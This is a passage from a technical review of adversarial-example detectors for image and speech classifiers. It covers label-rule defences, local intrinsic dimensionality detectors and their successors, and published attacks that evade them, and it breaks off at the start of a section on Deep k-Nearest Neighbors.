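A rejected image counts as a success if it is adversarial and as an error if it is normal, so the full defence scores higher under the transferred attack than under no attack. The defence did well against that attack, but its score fell to 60.7% when the attacker had both the weights and the rules. Most of the drop probably came from access to the weights, because APGD-CE reduced the score to 66.6% without using the rules.

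The comparison with Neural Rejection is close to a direct test of domain knowledge against a general method. Used only as a detector, the rule check did about as well as Neural Rejection against the two attackers who had the weights, but it lowered accuracy on normal images by about six points, while Neural Rejection didn't lower it at all. The full defence did much better, but it also used a network trained with the rules, and nobody tested Neural Rejection on that network. The results therefore support using domain knowledge in training more clearly than in detection.

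Even 60.7% may be too high. In another version of the experiment, with only the network's last layer retrained, the full defence kept 56.8% against the attacker who knew the rules but 47.8% against APGD-CE, which does not use them. An attacker who knows the rules can ignore them, so knowing them should not make the attack weaker. Gilmer and colleagues call this hardness inversion and treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation. APGD-CE restarts its search five times and adapts its step size, whereas the rule-aware attack used a simpler search of 50 steps. Adding the φ term to APGD-CE would have made a stronger test.

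The budgets were also small. If the ANIMALS images had the 224 × 224 pixels usual for this kind of network, an L2 distance of 0.5 amounts to changing every colour value by a third of a grey level. On CIFAR-100 the budget was only 0.03, and the full defence still fell from 56.7% to 37.6% against the attacker who knew the rules. Sotgiu found that a false class and its matching broader class often both scored high on this dataset.

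The detector tolerates imperfect rules. Sotgiu removed the ANIMALS rules that mention birds or mammals, and in another test added or corrupted four rules. The rule check still helped against the transferred attack in both cases, though less than with the full, correct set. This tolerance matters because people writing rules for a new task will make mistakes.

### The attacker can learn the domain too

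Melacci and colleagues concede that an attacker who has the rules can bypass their defence, though this takes a larger change to the image. They leave open how hard it would be to infer the rules, and Sotgiu thinks that attackers often won't have them. Relying on that is weak security when the rules are common knowledge. It also fails Kerckhoffs' principle, because a rule such as "cats are animals" is not secret and can't be replaced.

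*Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2022) showed that the rules may do little to hinder an informed attacker. It used a hierarchy of labels from WordNet, a public dictionary database, to check each image's labels for consistency. If the classifier reports a broad label such as "wheeled vehicle", it must also report at least one label beneath it, such as "bicycle". An attack that removed one label and held the others fixed usually broke this rule, and the check caught between 84% and 95% of its successful attempts across three classifiers and two datasets.

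Their improved attack first identifies which other labels must change. To hide a bicycle, it also removes "wheeled vehicle", unless another wheeled vehicle is in the picture, and then does the same for "vehicle" and so on up the hierarchy. It holds every remaining label fixed and runs projected gradient descent towards the resulting consistent set of labels. The check caught none of these attacks, which succeeded on 93% to 100% of images with changes of about one grey level per pixel. In five of the six tests, the consistent attack fooled the classifier more often than the one that held all other labels fixed, and in the sixth it was 0.1 points behind.

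Mahmood and Elhamifar's result exposes a weakness in any check on a model's outputs, although they did not attack Melacci's defence and their classifiers had no rule penalty in training. The rule that a bicycle is a vehicle limits which sets of labels are believable, but an attacker who can control one label can often control several. The need to keep malware working is a different kind of limit, because breaking the malware defeats the attacker's purpose.

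### Separate evaluations and familiar attacks

Every new defence also needs its own adaptive attack, and Tramèr and colleagues found that nobody could automate these attacks. Building a separate defence for each task therefore multiplies the work, and success on one task is weak evidence of success on another. In Sotgiu's experiments, the same method worked well on ANIMALS and less well on CIFAR-100. On PASCAL-Part, the rule check worked better with networks that had not trained on the rules, the reverse of the ANIMALS result. Supporters of task-specific defences can answer that a general defence also needs checking against the attackers each system will face, but its users can share the work of finding attacks on the method.

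Tuning a defence to a task can also lead its designers to tune it to known attacks. Gilmer and colleagues praise a spam filter by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley that resisted the deliberate misspellings common at the time. The filter was useful, but nothing about the task forced spammers to misspell words. If the attacker commits to a method first, the defender can collect examples and train on them, and can do so again when the method changes. That may be enough for spam, where each mistake does little harm, but it does not show that the defence will withstand an attacker who has studied it. The label-rule detector avoids this problem in training because it uses no adversarial examples, though its designers still chose which attacks to test.

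### Where the two sides disagree

Designers of universal detectors expect adversarial inputs to share a trace, such as a small change that grows as it passes through the network, but Gilmer and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. If an attack does not depend on the defender's model, it produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which a detector can learn to recognise. The distribution is not fixed when the attack depends on the model. A trace found in today's adversarial examples may therefore be specific to the search methods that produced them. This doubt applies equally to a task-specific detector trained on known attacks.

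The sides also disagree about whether a domain's structure limits what an attacker can do. Rules about labels constrained only attackers who did not take them into account. Requirements that come from the attacker's own goal, such as producing a program that works or a boxing match that people can watch, look more promising, but they may still leave the attacker a great deal of freedom. Gilmer and colleagues note that malware authors can change their code in a vast range of ways without changing what the program does.

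The remaining dispute is about what defenders can prove. Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for any classifier, but only for changes within a norm bound, which real attackers may ignore. The limits that matter in a particular task are often hard to state mathematically, and Gilmer and colleagues know of no obvious function for deciding whether an altered image has kept its content. Without such a function, a defender cannot prove that a model resists every alteration that keeps the content. A task-specific guarantee is more plausible where the limits are easier to state, as with a fixed list of permitted edits to a file.

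## How detection by local intrinsic dimensionality works

*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which measures how fast the number of neighbours of a point grows with distance from it. The detector examines only how an input's nearest neighbours are spread around it inside the network. It is a good test case for general-purpose defence because its design includes no facts about the task. Researchers still use it as a baseline for new detectors, for example in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026).

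### Dimension as a rate of growth

Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by 4, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 8. In m dimensions the factor is 2 to the power m. Anyone who knows the volumes V₁ and V₂ of two balls with the same centre, and their radii r₁ and r₂, can therefore work out the dimension:

m = ln(V₂ / V₁) / ln(r₂ / r₁)

For a dataset, the number of points inside each ball can replace the ball's volume. If 10 images lie within distance 1 of an image x and 40 within distance 2, the data around x behave as if they had two dimensions, even if each image consists of 3,072 numbers.

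LID applies the same idea to two radii that are almost equal. Let F(r) be the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of x, and F′(r) the rate at which this probability rises with r. Then

LID at distance r = r · F′(r) / F(r)

The ratio r · F′(r) / F(r) is roughly the percentage by which the number of neighbours grows when the radius r grows by 1%. If F(r) = c · r^m, then F′(r) = c · m · r^(m−1), and the ratio equals m at every radius. The LID of x is the limit of this ratio as r shrinks to zero.

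LID depends only on distances from one point, so it can differ from the dimension of the space that contains the data. *Unsupervised Feature Selection Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Chelly, Houle and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three sets of points on a flat page, whose LIDs around the centre are 1, 2 and 4. If a circle around the centre holds 120 points in each set, a circle 1.4 times as wide holds about 168, 235 and 461 points respectively. Michael Houle introduced LID and also co-wrote the 2018 detector paper.

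### Estimating LID from a few neighbours

Nobody knows F for real images, so LID has to be estimated from the distances r₁, r₂, …, r_k between x and its k nearest neighbours. Suppose F follows a power law near x, so that a neighbour within r_k has a probability of (r / r_k)^m of lying within r. The value of m that makes the observed distances most likely is then

LID ≈ −[ (1/k) · Σ ln(r_i / r_k) ]⁻¹

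Extreme value theory, the statistics of the smallest and largest values in a sample, justifies the power law for small enough neighbourhoods.

With k = 4 and neighbours at distances of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, the logarithms are −1.609, −0.693, −0.223 and 0. Their average is −0.631, so the LID is about 1.6. If the distances are 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.0, the average is −0.095 and the LID is about 10.5. The second LID is higher because the neighbours are all at nearly the same distance instead of appearing steadily as the radius grows. Neighbours in high-dimensional data are at similar distances because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface.

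Four neighbours are too few for a reliable estimate. If the power law holds and the distances are independent, the typical error is about 1/√k of the true value, which is 50% for k = 4 and 22% for k = 20. More neighbours reduce this error, but they lie farther away, and Chelly and colleagues warn that a large k may merge distinct local structures. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) recommends also using the distances between the neighbours themselves, which the formula above ignores.

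### Why an adversarial example should have a high LID

Ma's group started from the common assumption that natural images of one kind occupy a thin surface (a manifold) in the space of all possible images. A normal image's neighbours lie along this surface, so its LID should be close to the surface's dimension, which is fairly low. An attacker can change every pixel independently, so the altered image very probably leaves the surface while staying near it. Its neighbours should then come from several surfaces, since an image surrounded mostly by its original class would probably still get the right label. Together they spread over more dimensions than any one surface has. Ma and colleagues call this "dimensional escape" in their conference slides.

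LID should change much only if the attack moves the input a long way relative to the spacing of its neighbours. For example, suppose the neighbours at 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 lie on a flat sheet with x, and an attacker lifts x off the sheet by a height h. Each distance r becomes √(r² + h²). A lift of 1 raises the LID from 1.6 to about 6.0, because every neighbour is now at least 1 away. A lift of 0.1 raises it only to about 1.7.

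An imperceptible change to the pixels may be too small to affect LID noticeably at the input, but a network can magnify the change from layer to layer. Evidence from CIFAR-10 fits this explanation. Ma and colleagues measured LID at 26 stages of a network and found that it began to distinguish adversarial examples from other images only at the fully connected layers near the end. The difference was clearest at the final output.

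Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, noted that earlier work had explained this effect intuitively but had not justified it theoretically. They derived upper and lower bounds on the LID of an altered point, and both bounds rose with the size of the change in tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, they measured each change relative to the distance between the original image and another image in the dataset, and tested changes up to 2.5 times that distance. The bounds became numerically unstable for changes close to zero. Their work supports the claim that large changes raise LID, but provides less evidence about the small changes that attackers usually try to make.

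### What density misses

Earlier detectors measured how densely other data points surrounded an input. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) used kernel density to compare an input's activations (the numbers a layer produces for it) at the last hidden layer with those of every training image of the predicted class. Each training image added exp(−d²/σ²) to a total, where d is the distance between its activations and the input's, and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly the contribution shrinks with distance. A low total suggests that the input lies far from normal members of that class.

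An adversarial example can lie close to the wrong class and still have a high density. Feinman's group therefore added a second measure, Bayesian uncertainty. They ran the network 50 times on the same input, each time switching off a random selection of units, and measured how much the outputs varied. Large variation suggests that the network's prediction is uncertain.

Ma's group drew an example in which density fails to distinguish a normal point from an adversarial one. Each point has 50 neighbours within a fixed distance, the same average distance to its nearest neighbours (0.19) and the same kernel density (0.92). But the normal point's LID is about 1.53, while the adversarial point's is about 4.36. The two sets of distances above show how this can happen. Both contain four neighbours within distance 1, and shrinking the distances in the second set by just under a third makes the averages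 equal. The second set's LID stays at 10.5 because the formula uses only ratios of distances.

### From LID values to a detector

The detector needs a trained classifier, a supply of normal images and at least one attack to learn from. Ma and colleagues built it in these steps:

1. Take a minibatch of 100 normal images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Make an adversarial copy of each image with a chosen attack, and a noisy copy with random noise of the same size as the attack's change.
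3. Feed all 300 images through the network and record their activations at every layer.
4. At each layer, find each image's k nearest neighbours among the 100 normal images and calculate its LID. Each image now has one LID value per layer.
5. Repeat for the other minibatches, then train a logistic regression to separate the adversarial images from the normal and noisy ones.

The logistic regression gives each layer a weight, adds up the weighted LIDs and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. To check a new input, the operator calculates its LIDs against a minibatch of normal training images and applies the same weights.

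The noisy copies are included to stop the detector from flagging every disturbed image. At the network's output, noisy images had almost the same LIDs as normal ones, but this may depend on the noise being weak. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues, 2026) found that strong harmless noise also raised LID in speech models. With weak noise, LID returned towards its normal level, while adversarial recordings still had a raised LID in the early layers.

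A minibatch of 100 is small enough to raise doubts about what the detector measures. All three datasets in the experiments have ten classes, so a minibatch contains roughly ten images of each. If k is 20, about half of even a normal image's nearest neighbours must belong to other classes. Suppose that near the network's output a normal image has nine neighbours at distance 0.01 and eleven at distance 1. Its LID is about 0.5. If an attack leaves the image at distance 0.5 from the nine and 1 from the rest, its LID is about 3.2. In this simplified case, LID measures how tightly an image sits within a class rather than the dimension of a surface. That could still be useful for detection, but an attacker could then try to evade it by moving the image deeper into the wrong class.

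Ma's group acknowledge that the estimator is unstable on samples this small, but argue that training the detector more than compensates for this instability. They also found that minibatches of 1,000 gave a higher peak AUC.

### Results on known attacks

The experiments covered MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. They used five attacks: the fast gradient method, two iterated versions of it, the Carlini-Wagner attack and the saliency map attack. One iterated version stops as soon as the network makes a mistake, and the other always takes 50 steps. The saliency map attack changes a few pixels at a time, choosing those with the most effect on the network's output.

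The table gives the AUC in per cent. For each column, the detector was tested on the same attack it was trained on, but with different images.

| Dataset and measure | Fast gradient | Iterated, early stop | Iterated, 50 steps | Saliency map | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, kernel density | 78.12 | 98.14 | 98.61 | 68.77 | 95.15 |
| MNIST, Bayesian uncertainty | 32.37 | 91.55 | 25.46 | 88.74 | 71.30 |
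| MNIST, both | 82.43 | 99.20 | 98.81 | 90.12 | 95.35 |
| MNIST, LID | 96.89 | 99.60 | 99.83 | 92.24 | 99.24 |
| CIFAR-10, kernel density | 64.92 | 68.38 | 98.70 | 85.77 | 91.35 |
| CIFAR-10, Bayesian uncertainty | 70.53 | 81.60 | 97.32 | 87.36 | 91.39 |
| CIFAR-10, both | 70.40 | 81.33 | 98.90 | 88.91 | 93.77 |
| CIFAR-10, LID | 82.38 | 82.51 | 99.78 | 95.87 | 98.94 |
| SVHN, kernel density | 70.39 | 77.18 | 99.57 | 86.46 | 87.41 |
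| SVHN, Bayesian uncertainty | 86.78 | 84.07 | 86.93 | 91.33 | 87.13 |
| SVHN, both | 86.86 | 83.63 | 99.52 | 93.19 | 90.66 |
| SVHN, LID | 97.61 | 87.55 | 99.72 | 95.07 | 97.60 |

LID had the highest AUC in all fifteen comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. This may be partly because the LID detector used every layer, while kernel density used only the last hidden layer.

The detector's lowest AUC was 82.38%, against the fast gradient method on CIFAR-10. This is surprising because the fast gradient method is the weakest of the five attacks. It also changed the CIFAR-10 images more than the Carlini-Wagner attack did, by an average L2 distance of 2.74 compared with 0.37. If larger changes were always easier to detect, as the theory for pixel distances suggests, the detector should have had a higher AUC against the fast gradient method than against the Carlini-Wagner attack.

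The high AUC against the Carlini-Wagner attack also depends on how the group ran the attack. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) point out in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces of Adversarial Examples* that these examples had an attack confidence of κ = 0, so they only just landed in the wrong class. Few normal images lie so close to a boundary between classes, which may make such examples easy to detect. When Lu's group retrained the detector on CIFAR-10, it caught 89% of the examples from this attack, with an AUC of 99.05%, but only 43% of those from another attack, with an AUC of 82.22%.

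Apart from one adaptive test by Ma's group, every attack in these experiments was oblivious. Ma and colleagues describe their main goal as understanding adversarial examples rather than building a pure defence. They used the attacks' default settings and left the study of attack confidence to future work.

### Training on one attack and testing on others

A detector that works only on the attacks it was trained on would be of limited use as a general-purpose defence. Ma's group therefore trained a CIFAR-10 detector only on fast gradient examples and tested it on the other four attacks. The table compares its AUC on each attack with that of a detector trained on that attack and with those of the two older measures.

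| Measure and training attack | Iterated, early stop | Iterated, 50 steps | Saliency map | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID, same attack | 82.51 | 99.78 | 95.87 | 98.94 |
| LID, fast gradient | 82.30 | 91.61 | 89.93 | 93.32 |
| Kernel density, fast gradient | 69.15 | 89.71 | 85.72 | 91.22 |
| Bayesian uncertainty, fast gradient | 81.67 | 2.65 | 86.79 | 91.27 |

The LID detector had an AUC of 82.30% to 93.32% against attacks that were not in its training data. It did better against three of them than against the fast gradient method, which it was trained on. Ma's group took this as a sign that different attacks produce regions with similar dimensional properties. If each attack left its own pattern of LIDs across the layers, weights fitted to one pattern would be of little use for the others.

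A detector can fail badly when attacks do not share a pattern. The AUC of 2.65% is far below chance, which means the detector ranked almost every adversarial example as more normal than the normal images. Fast gradient examples tend to make the network less certain, so the detector had learned to treat uncertainty as a sign of an attack. But 50 steps of the iterated attack can push an image well past the boundary, where the network is more certain than usual. The measure still separated the two groups almost perfectly, but in the opposite direction, and a detector trained on the iterated attack scored 97.32%.

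The evidence for a common signature is weaker than it appears from the LID row. Two of the four "new" attacks repeat the fast gradient step, so some similarity is expected. The saliency map and Carlini-Wagner attacks are a better test, and the detector scored about six points lower on them than it did when trained on the attack being tested. The group tested only one network and one dataset, and trained on only one of the five attacks. The four attacks were also not entirely new to the detector, because the group had chosen the k with the highest average AUC across all five.

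The idea of training on one simple attack spread beyond LID. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) also combines one score per layer by logistic regression, but its score is an input's distance from the nearest class average, adjusted for how widely the classes spread. In one experiment, which tested whether the method could pick out house-number photographs fed to a CIFAR-10 network, tuning on house numbers gave an AUC of 99.1% and tuning on fast gradient examples gave 95.5%. Fast gradient examples can therefore replace some other kinds of unusual input for tuning, although nobody had designed the house numbers to evade a detector.

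### How much tuning the detector needed

Ma's group tuned k separately for each dataset, trying values from 10 to 100, and chose 20 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 30 for SVHN. LID needed less adjustment than kernel density, whose best bandwidths on the three datasets were 3.79, 0.26 and 1.0, and its AUC varied less as its parameter changed. To measure shifts in LID for speech, Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues chose k separately for each combination of model, disturbance type and noise level, partly by how far LID rose above its level for clean speech.

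This tuning does not make LID a task-specific defence, because the designers used no knowledge of digits or house numbers, and someone with a new dataset could repeat the search without understanding the task. But both the search and the logistic regression need examples of attacks as well as normal data, since the search chooses the k that best separates the two. So although the formula for LID is general, the finished detector is fitted to one network, one dataset and whichever attacks its designers had available.

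## Attacks on the dimensionality detector and its later versions

Ma and colleagues tested their LID detector against one attack designed to evade it. The attack nearly always failed, and they concluded that adding LID to the attacker's objective did not make detection harder. The same year, other researchers fooled the detector with adversarial examples made without taking the detector into account.

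### The first adaptive attack

The attack was a modified Carlini-Wagner attack. It searched for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + α · (classification loss + LID penalty)

The classification loss falls as the network moves towards a wrong answer, and the penalty falls as the LID of x′ falls. The constant α, which the attack finds by trial, balances these two terms against the size of the change. The penalty uses LID only at the last layer before the network converts its scores to probabilities.

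Ma's group ran the attack on 1,000 normal images. Against a detector that measured LID only at that layer, it failed on 100% of the MNIST images, 95.7% of the CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of the SVHN images. Against a detector that used every layer, it failed every time on all three datasets. Carlini and Wagner had used the same approach against the kernel density detector and made detection much harder.

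The result for the all-layer detector is weak evidence, because the attack did not target that detector. On CIFAR-10 the detector measured LID at 26 stages of the network, and the attack tried to lower LID at only one.

More seriously, Athalye and colleagues found that the attack's search failed on some images even though solutions existed. The attack had no limit on the size of the perturbation, so it should have succeeded on every image. It could, for example, have turned a picture of a dog into an ordinary picture of a truck, which the network would label "truck" and which would usually have a normal LID. This picture would satisfy the formula, although it would not be an adversarial example because its true label would have changed.

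The search failed because the gradient of the LID penalty treats an image's current nearest neighbours as fixed, although they change as the image moves. Suppose an image has four neighbours at distances of 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.0, which gives an LID of about 10.5, and a fifth image lies at 1.01. LID depends on each distance divided by the largest, so the attacker can try to lower it by moving the image away from its fourth neighbour. If that neighbour ends up at 1.2 and the other distances stay the same, the formula for the original four gives an LID of 4.3. But the image at 1.01 is now the fourth neighbour, so the actual LID is 9.8.

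The attacker may need to move towards a different group of images, and the gradient for the current neighbours may not point there. When Athalye and colleagues examined attacks with an LID penalty, the resulting images either failed to fool the classifier or still triggered the detector. They classed this as a form of gradient shattering, in which a defence leaves the attacker with missing or misleading gradients. Designers can cause it unintentionally, as seems to have happened here.

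### High confidence was enough

Athalye and colleagues dropped the LID penalty instead of trying to repair it, and attacked the classifier alone, looking for high-confidence adversarial examples with small L-infinity changes. They tested these examples on two detectors: one from Ma's group, trained on the Carlini-Wagner attack, and one they trained themselves on the fast gradient sign method.

The attack cut the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 2% with changes of at most 0.015, or about 4 grey levels. The LID detector flagged 3% of the adversarial examples and 2% of the unmodified test images, which makes it close to useless. The paper's summary table lists an accuracy of 5% at the larger limit of 0.031. The paper doesn't explain why this figure is higher, but the detector does badly on either figure.

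This attack was oblivious because the search did not use the detector. Athalye and colleagues knew about the detector when they chose high confidence, but an attacker unaware of LID might make the same choice, because high confidence also helps examples transfer between models.

The earlier example of an image with nine neighbours from one class and eleven from others suggests why high confidence helps the attacker. LID was about 0.5 for a normal image and about 3.2 for an adversarial image that stopped at distance 0.5 from the nine neighbours. If the attack continues until that distance is 0.05, the classifier becomes more certain of the wrong answer and the image's LID falls to about 0.7, which looks normal to the detector.

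Ma and colleagues had told Athalye's group directly that LID was not meant as a defence, and their paper claimed robustness only against the normal, low-confidence version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, so the new attack did not disprove any security claim they had made. But it did undermine what they inferred from their own adaptive attack, and it matters to anyone who uses LID to protect a real system.

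### Retraining on high-confidence examples

An obvious response is to train the detector on high-confidence examples too. Lu and colleagues tried this using the networks that Ma's group had released. They set the attack confidence κ to five values from 0 to 40 and trained a separate detector for each attack at each value. This favours the defender, who would not normally know which attack or κ to expect. They then trained detectors on examples from all five values together.

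The table shows the percentage of Carlini-Wagner examples that each kind of detector caught.

| κ | CIFAR-10, trained on this κ | CIFAR-10, trained on all | MNIST, trained on this κ | MNIST, trained on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.17 | 44.58 | 58.56 | 44.75 |
| 10 | 65.35 | 43.05 | 53.83 | 44.75 |
| 20 | 43.18 | 42.67 | 36.79 | 31.14 |
| 30 | 43.31 | 43.69 | 31.45 | 31.85 |
| 40 | 40.38 | 41.65 | 48.89 | 39.21 |

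Even when trained with the same κ used in the attack, the CIFAR-10 detector caught fewer than half of the adversarial examples at κ = 20 and above. Training on all five κ settings did not improve detection of high-confidence examples, and it halved the detection rate at κ = 0. Lu and colleagues call this surprising, since the detector had five times as many adversarial examples to learn from. Perhaps low- and high-confidence examples differ from normal images in different ways, and a logistic regression with one weight per layer can't fit both.

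These detection rates are hard to interpret because they come without false positive rates. The AUC results are less severe. On CIFAR-10, AUC fell from 99.05% at κ = 0 to 82.87% at κ = 40 for detectors trained on the matching setting, and stayed between 82% and 84.2% for the mixed detector. LID therefore still carried some information about high-confidence examples when the detector had trained on them. The detectors in Athalye and colleagues' test had not trained on such examples, and that attack limited L-infinity rather than L2 changes.

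Attacks can also evade the detector without high confidence. Lu's group also used the elastic-net attack, which adds an L1 penalty to the Carlini-Wagner attack and so favours changes concentrated in fewer pixels. At κ = 0 on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 43% or 65% of the elastic-net examples, depending only on which rule the attack used to choose among the successful ones.

Their last experiment tested an attacker without access to the classifier. They made adversarial examples on a different network and submitted them to the protected one. The detector caught only 1% of the Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-10 at κ = 0, but this did little harm because the protected network classified 96% of them correctly. The more important measure is the share of examples that both fooled the classifier and escaped the detector. At κ = 40, subtracting the other outcomes leaves about 10% on CIFAR-10 and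 61% on MNIST. The elastic-net attack did better, with about 19% and 68%. In all four cases, the detector caught between 30% and 40% of the examples that fooled the classifier.

### Keeping the distances separate

Later researchers tried to get more out of the same neighbours. Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper (2022), in *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection*, argue that the LID formula discards useful information when it averages over the neighbours. Neighbours at distances of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 give an LID of about 1.6, and so do neighbours at 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.0. Their version, multiLID, keeps the terms of the average separate:

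−ln(r₁ / r_k), −ln(r₂ / r_k), …, −ln(r_k / r_k)

The first set of distances then becomes 1.61, 0.69, 0.22 and 0, and the second becomes 0.92, 0.92, 0.69 and 0. With 20 neighbours at each of 13 layers, an image has 260 features instead of 13. Lorenz and colleagues also chose the layers more carefully and replaced the logistic regression with a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

The tests covered six attacks on five combinations of network and dataset, including ImageNet. The AUC of ordinary LID ranged from 56.3% to 100%, while that of multiLID was 100.0% in all thirty cases. Most of multiLID's performance came from using the distances separately, since even a logistic regression on them had an F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, of at least 98.0%.

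Each test set held only 400 images, so a perfect score on this test is compatible with a true error rate of about 0.7%, which would still be too high where attacks are rare. The random forest also did well at every perturbation size tested, even where the logistic regression got worse. Such uniform scores could also come from an accidental difference between the normal and adversarial images, like the blank borders that once misled researchers working on MNIST, though the paper gives no evidence of a particular one.

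No attack in the paper targeted multiLID itself. Lorenz and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem, because they tested each attack separately with fixed settings, and they write that a detector's robustness to attackers who disguise their examples still needs checking. Neither a random forest nor a changing set of neighbours has a useful gradient, so a simple adaptive attack would probably fail, but Ma's test showed that such a failure proves little. An attacker could use the real detector for the forward pass and a smooth approximation to compute gradients, a technique that Athalye and colleagues used against several other defences.

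### Measuring gradients instead of activations

Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025), in *GradID*, measure the intrinsic dimensionality of gradients instead of activations. For each input, their detector computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of the network's last layer, which describes how training on that input would adjust those weights. They argue that adversarial examples lie in steep, narrow regions of the loss, which forces their gradients into fewer directions. They therefore expect the gradients of adversarial examples to have a lower dimension than those of normal inputs. Ma's group expected adversarial examples to have a higher dimension, but they measured activations, so both claims can be true.

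GradID checks an input by adding the input's gradient to a reference set of gradients from normal images and estimating the dimension of the enlarged set. It flags the input if the estimate is unusually low or high. On CIFAR-10, it caught between 92.7% and 100% of the adversarial examples from five attacks. On selected photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, it caught between 85.4% and 95.3%.

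GradID's thresholds are the 10th and 90th percentiles of the values for normal images, so it should flag about 20% of normal inputs. The paper compares GradID's detection rates with those of nine other detectors, but the comparison omits false positive rates, so it doesn't establish which detector is better.

A bigger problem is that the detection algorithm takes a label as well as an input, and the paper defines the loss using the true label, which a deployed classifier doesn't have. If it did, it could detect every successful attack just by comparing that label with the network's prediction. If the experiments used true labels, as the definitions suggest, the detection rates may be due more to the labels than to dimensionality. An operator could use the predicted label instead, but the loss on a high-confidence adversarial example would then be close to zero, as it is on a confidently classified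 normal image.

Razmjoo and colleagues also tested a setting where labels are available. Several clients train a shared model, and a server checks their gradients in batches. GradID identified malicious clients with over 95% accuracy in a simulation on SVHN with five clients.

Neither setting included an attack aimed at GradID itself. Razmjoo and colleagues acknowledge a "primary focus on non-adaptive attacks" and leave adaptive ones to future work. Their Carlini-Wagner attack used κ = 2, well below the values at which Lu's group found that the LID detector performed poorly.

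### Layer-by-layer LID in speech models

Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues applied LID to two speech models, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0. They note that earlier work had found raised LID in altered text as well as altered images. Speech is harder because a model produces a separate set of activations for every short frame of a recording. They calculated LID for each frame, took the harmonic mean of the values, and gave a logistic regression one number for each of the model's 12 layers.

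The detector had to tell adversarial recordings from recordings with harmless disturbances of the same strength: random noise, a babble of voices or a second speaker. This is harder and more realistic than telling them from clean recordings. The experiments used 918 recordings and projected gradient descent with 300 steps. One version of the attack disrupted the transcription directly, and the other moved the model's final activations as far as possible from their original values.

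The AUC was 1.00 when the disturbance was as strong as the speech, and fell as low as 0.78 when the disturbance had a hundredth of the speech's amplitude. The 0.78 is not very worrying, because none of those attacks did enough damage at that strength to count as a success. At a tenth of the speech's amplitude, 28% of the transcription attacks on WavLM succeeded, and catching 95% of the adversarial recordings meant flagging 20% of the harmless ones. The same attack on wav2vec 2.0 succeeded 78% of the time, but catching 95% of the adversarial recordings meant flagging only 2% of the harmless ones.

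In wav2vec 2.0, harmless babble noise as strong as the speech raised overall LID by 7.51, more than the 6.21 caused by the transcription attack. The detector still separated the attack from the harmless disturbances perfectly, so it must have relied on the pattern of LID across layers rather than on overall LID.

Each detector was trained on the same model, attack and attack strength it was tested on, and none of the attacks was designed to keep local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) low. The version of the attack that moved the final activations as far as possible did nearly the opposite of what an attacker would do to evade a detector that examines activations. All the attacks were untargeted, meaning they were meant to spoil the transcription rather than produce a particular command.

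### Whether adversarial examples share a high LID

Athalye and colleagues asked whether a large LID is a basic property of all adversarial examples or a by-product of certain attacks. Their result favours the second answer, since they found adversarial examples that the detector could hardly distinguish from normal images.

Lorenz and colleagues repeated Ma's test, training an LID detector on fast gradient examples and using it on five other attacks. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, the AUC was about 50% for all five, compared with 82% to 93% in Ma's test. Part of the difference may be because Ma's group rescaled the data from each new attack to fit the training data.

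On ImageNet, the pattern sometimes reversed. Lorenz's group trained detectors on the Carlini-Wagner attack or on DeepFool, which also looks for the smallest change that causes an error. On projected gradient descent and two similar attacks, these detectors had an AUC between 0.0% and 1.2%. A random forest transferred better. When it was trained on projected gradient descent, its AUC on the other attacks averaged 96.5% for the larger CIFAR-10 network and 87.2% for ImageNet. When it was trained on the fast gradient sign method, the averages were only 77.0% and 52.6%.

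These results fit the idea that LID reflects where an attack stops, which the attacker can choose, rather than whether an input is adversarial. Attacks that minimise the change stop just inside the wrong class, while projected gradient descent can use the whole budget to go deeper into it.

The theoretical argument from Weerasinghe and colleagues does not rule out an attack that finds altered points with low LID. Their bounds on an altered point's LID compare the number of data points that are as close to it as the original point with the number that are as close as some other normal point. The bounds therefore depend on how the data lie around the altered point, as well as on the size of the change. In their experiments, which used 50 starting points from each dataset, a gradient attack nearly always moved the point away from the normal reference point. Nothing in the attack's objective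 favoured staying close to the reference point, and they did not test an attack that searched for low LID. They also did not build a detector, so they could not test an adaptive attack against one.

The evaluations of multiLID, GradID and the speech detector do not show how each would perform against an attack that targets its full detection score and uses gradients that account for changing neighbours. A fair test would also vary the confidence and measure false positives on ordinary inputs. None of the three detectors uses facts about what its inputs depict or say, so their results do not show whether using them would make the detectors harder to evade.

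## Nearest-neighbour detectors and the attacks on them

The LID detector and its successors use only the distances between an input and its neighbours. A detector can also use the neighbours' labels. If a network labels an image "dog" but most of the training images with similar internal representations are cats, the label is suspect. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, built a classifier on this comparison, with a score that warns of suspect predictions. They wanted predictions to be harder to attack and also easier to explain, since a person can look at the neighbours behind each one.

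### How Deep k-Nearest Neighbors works

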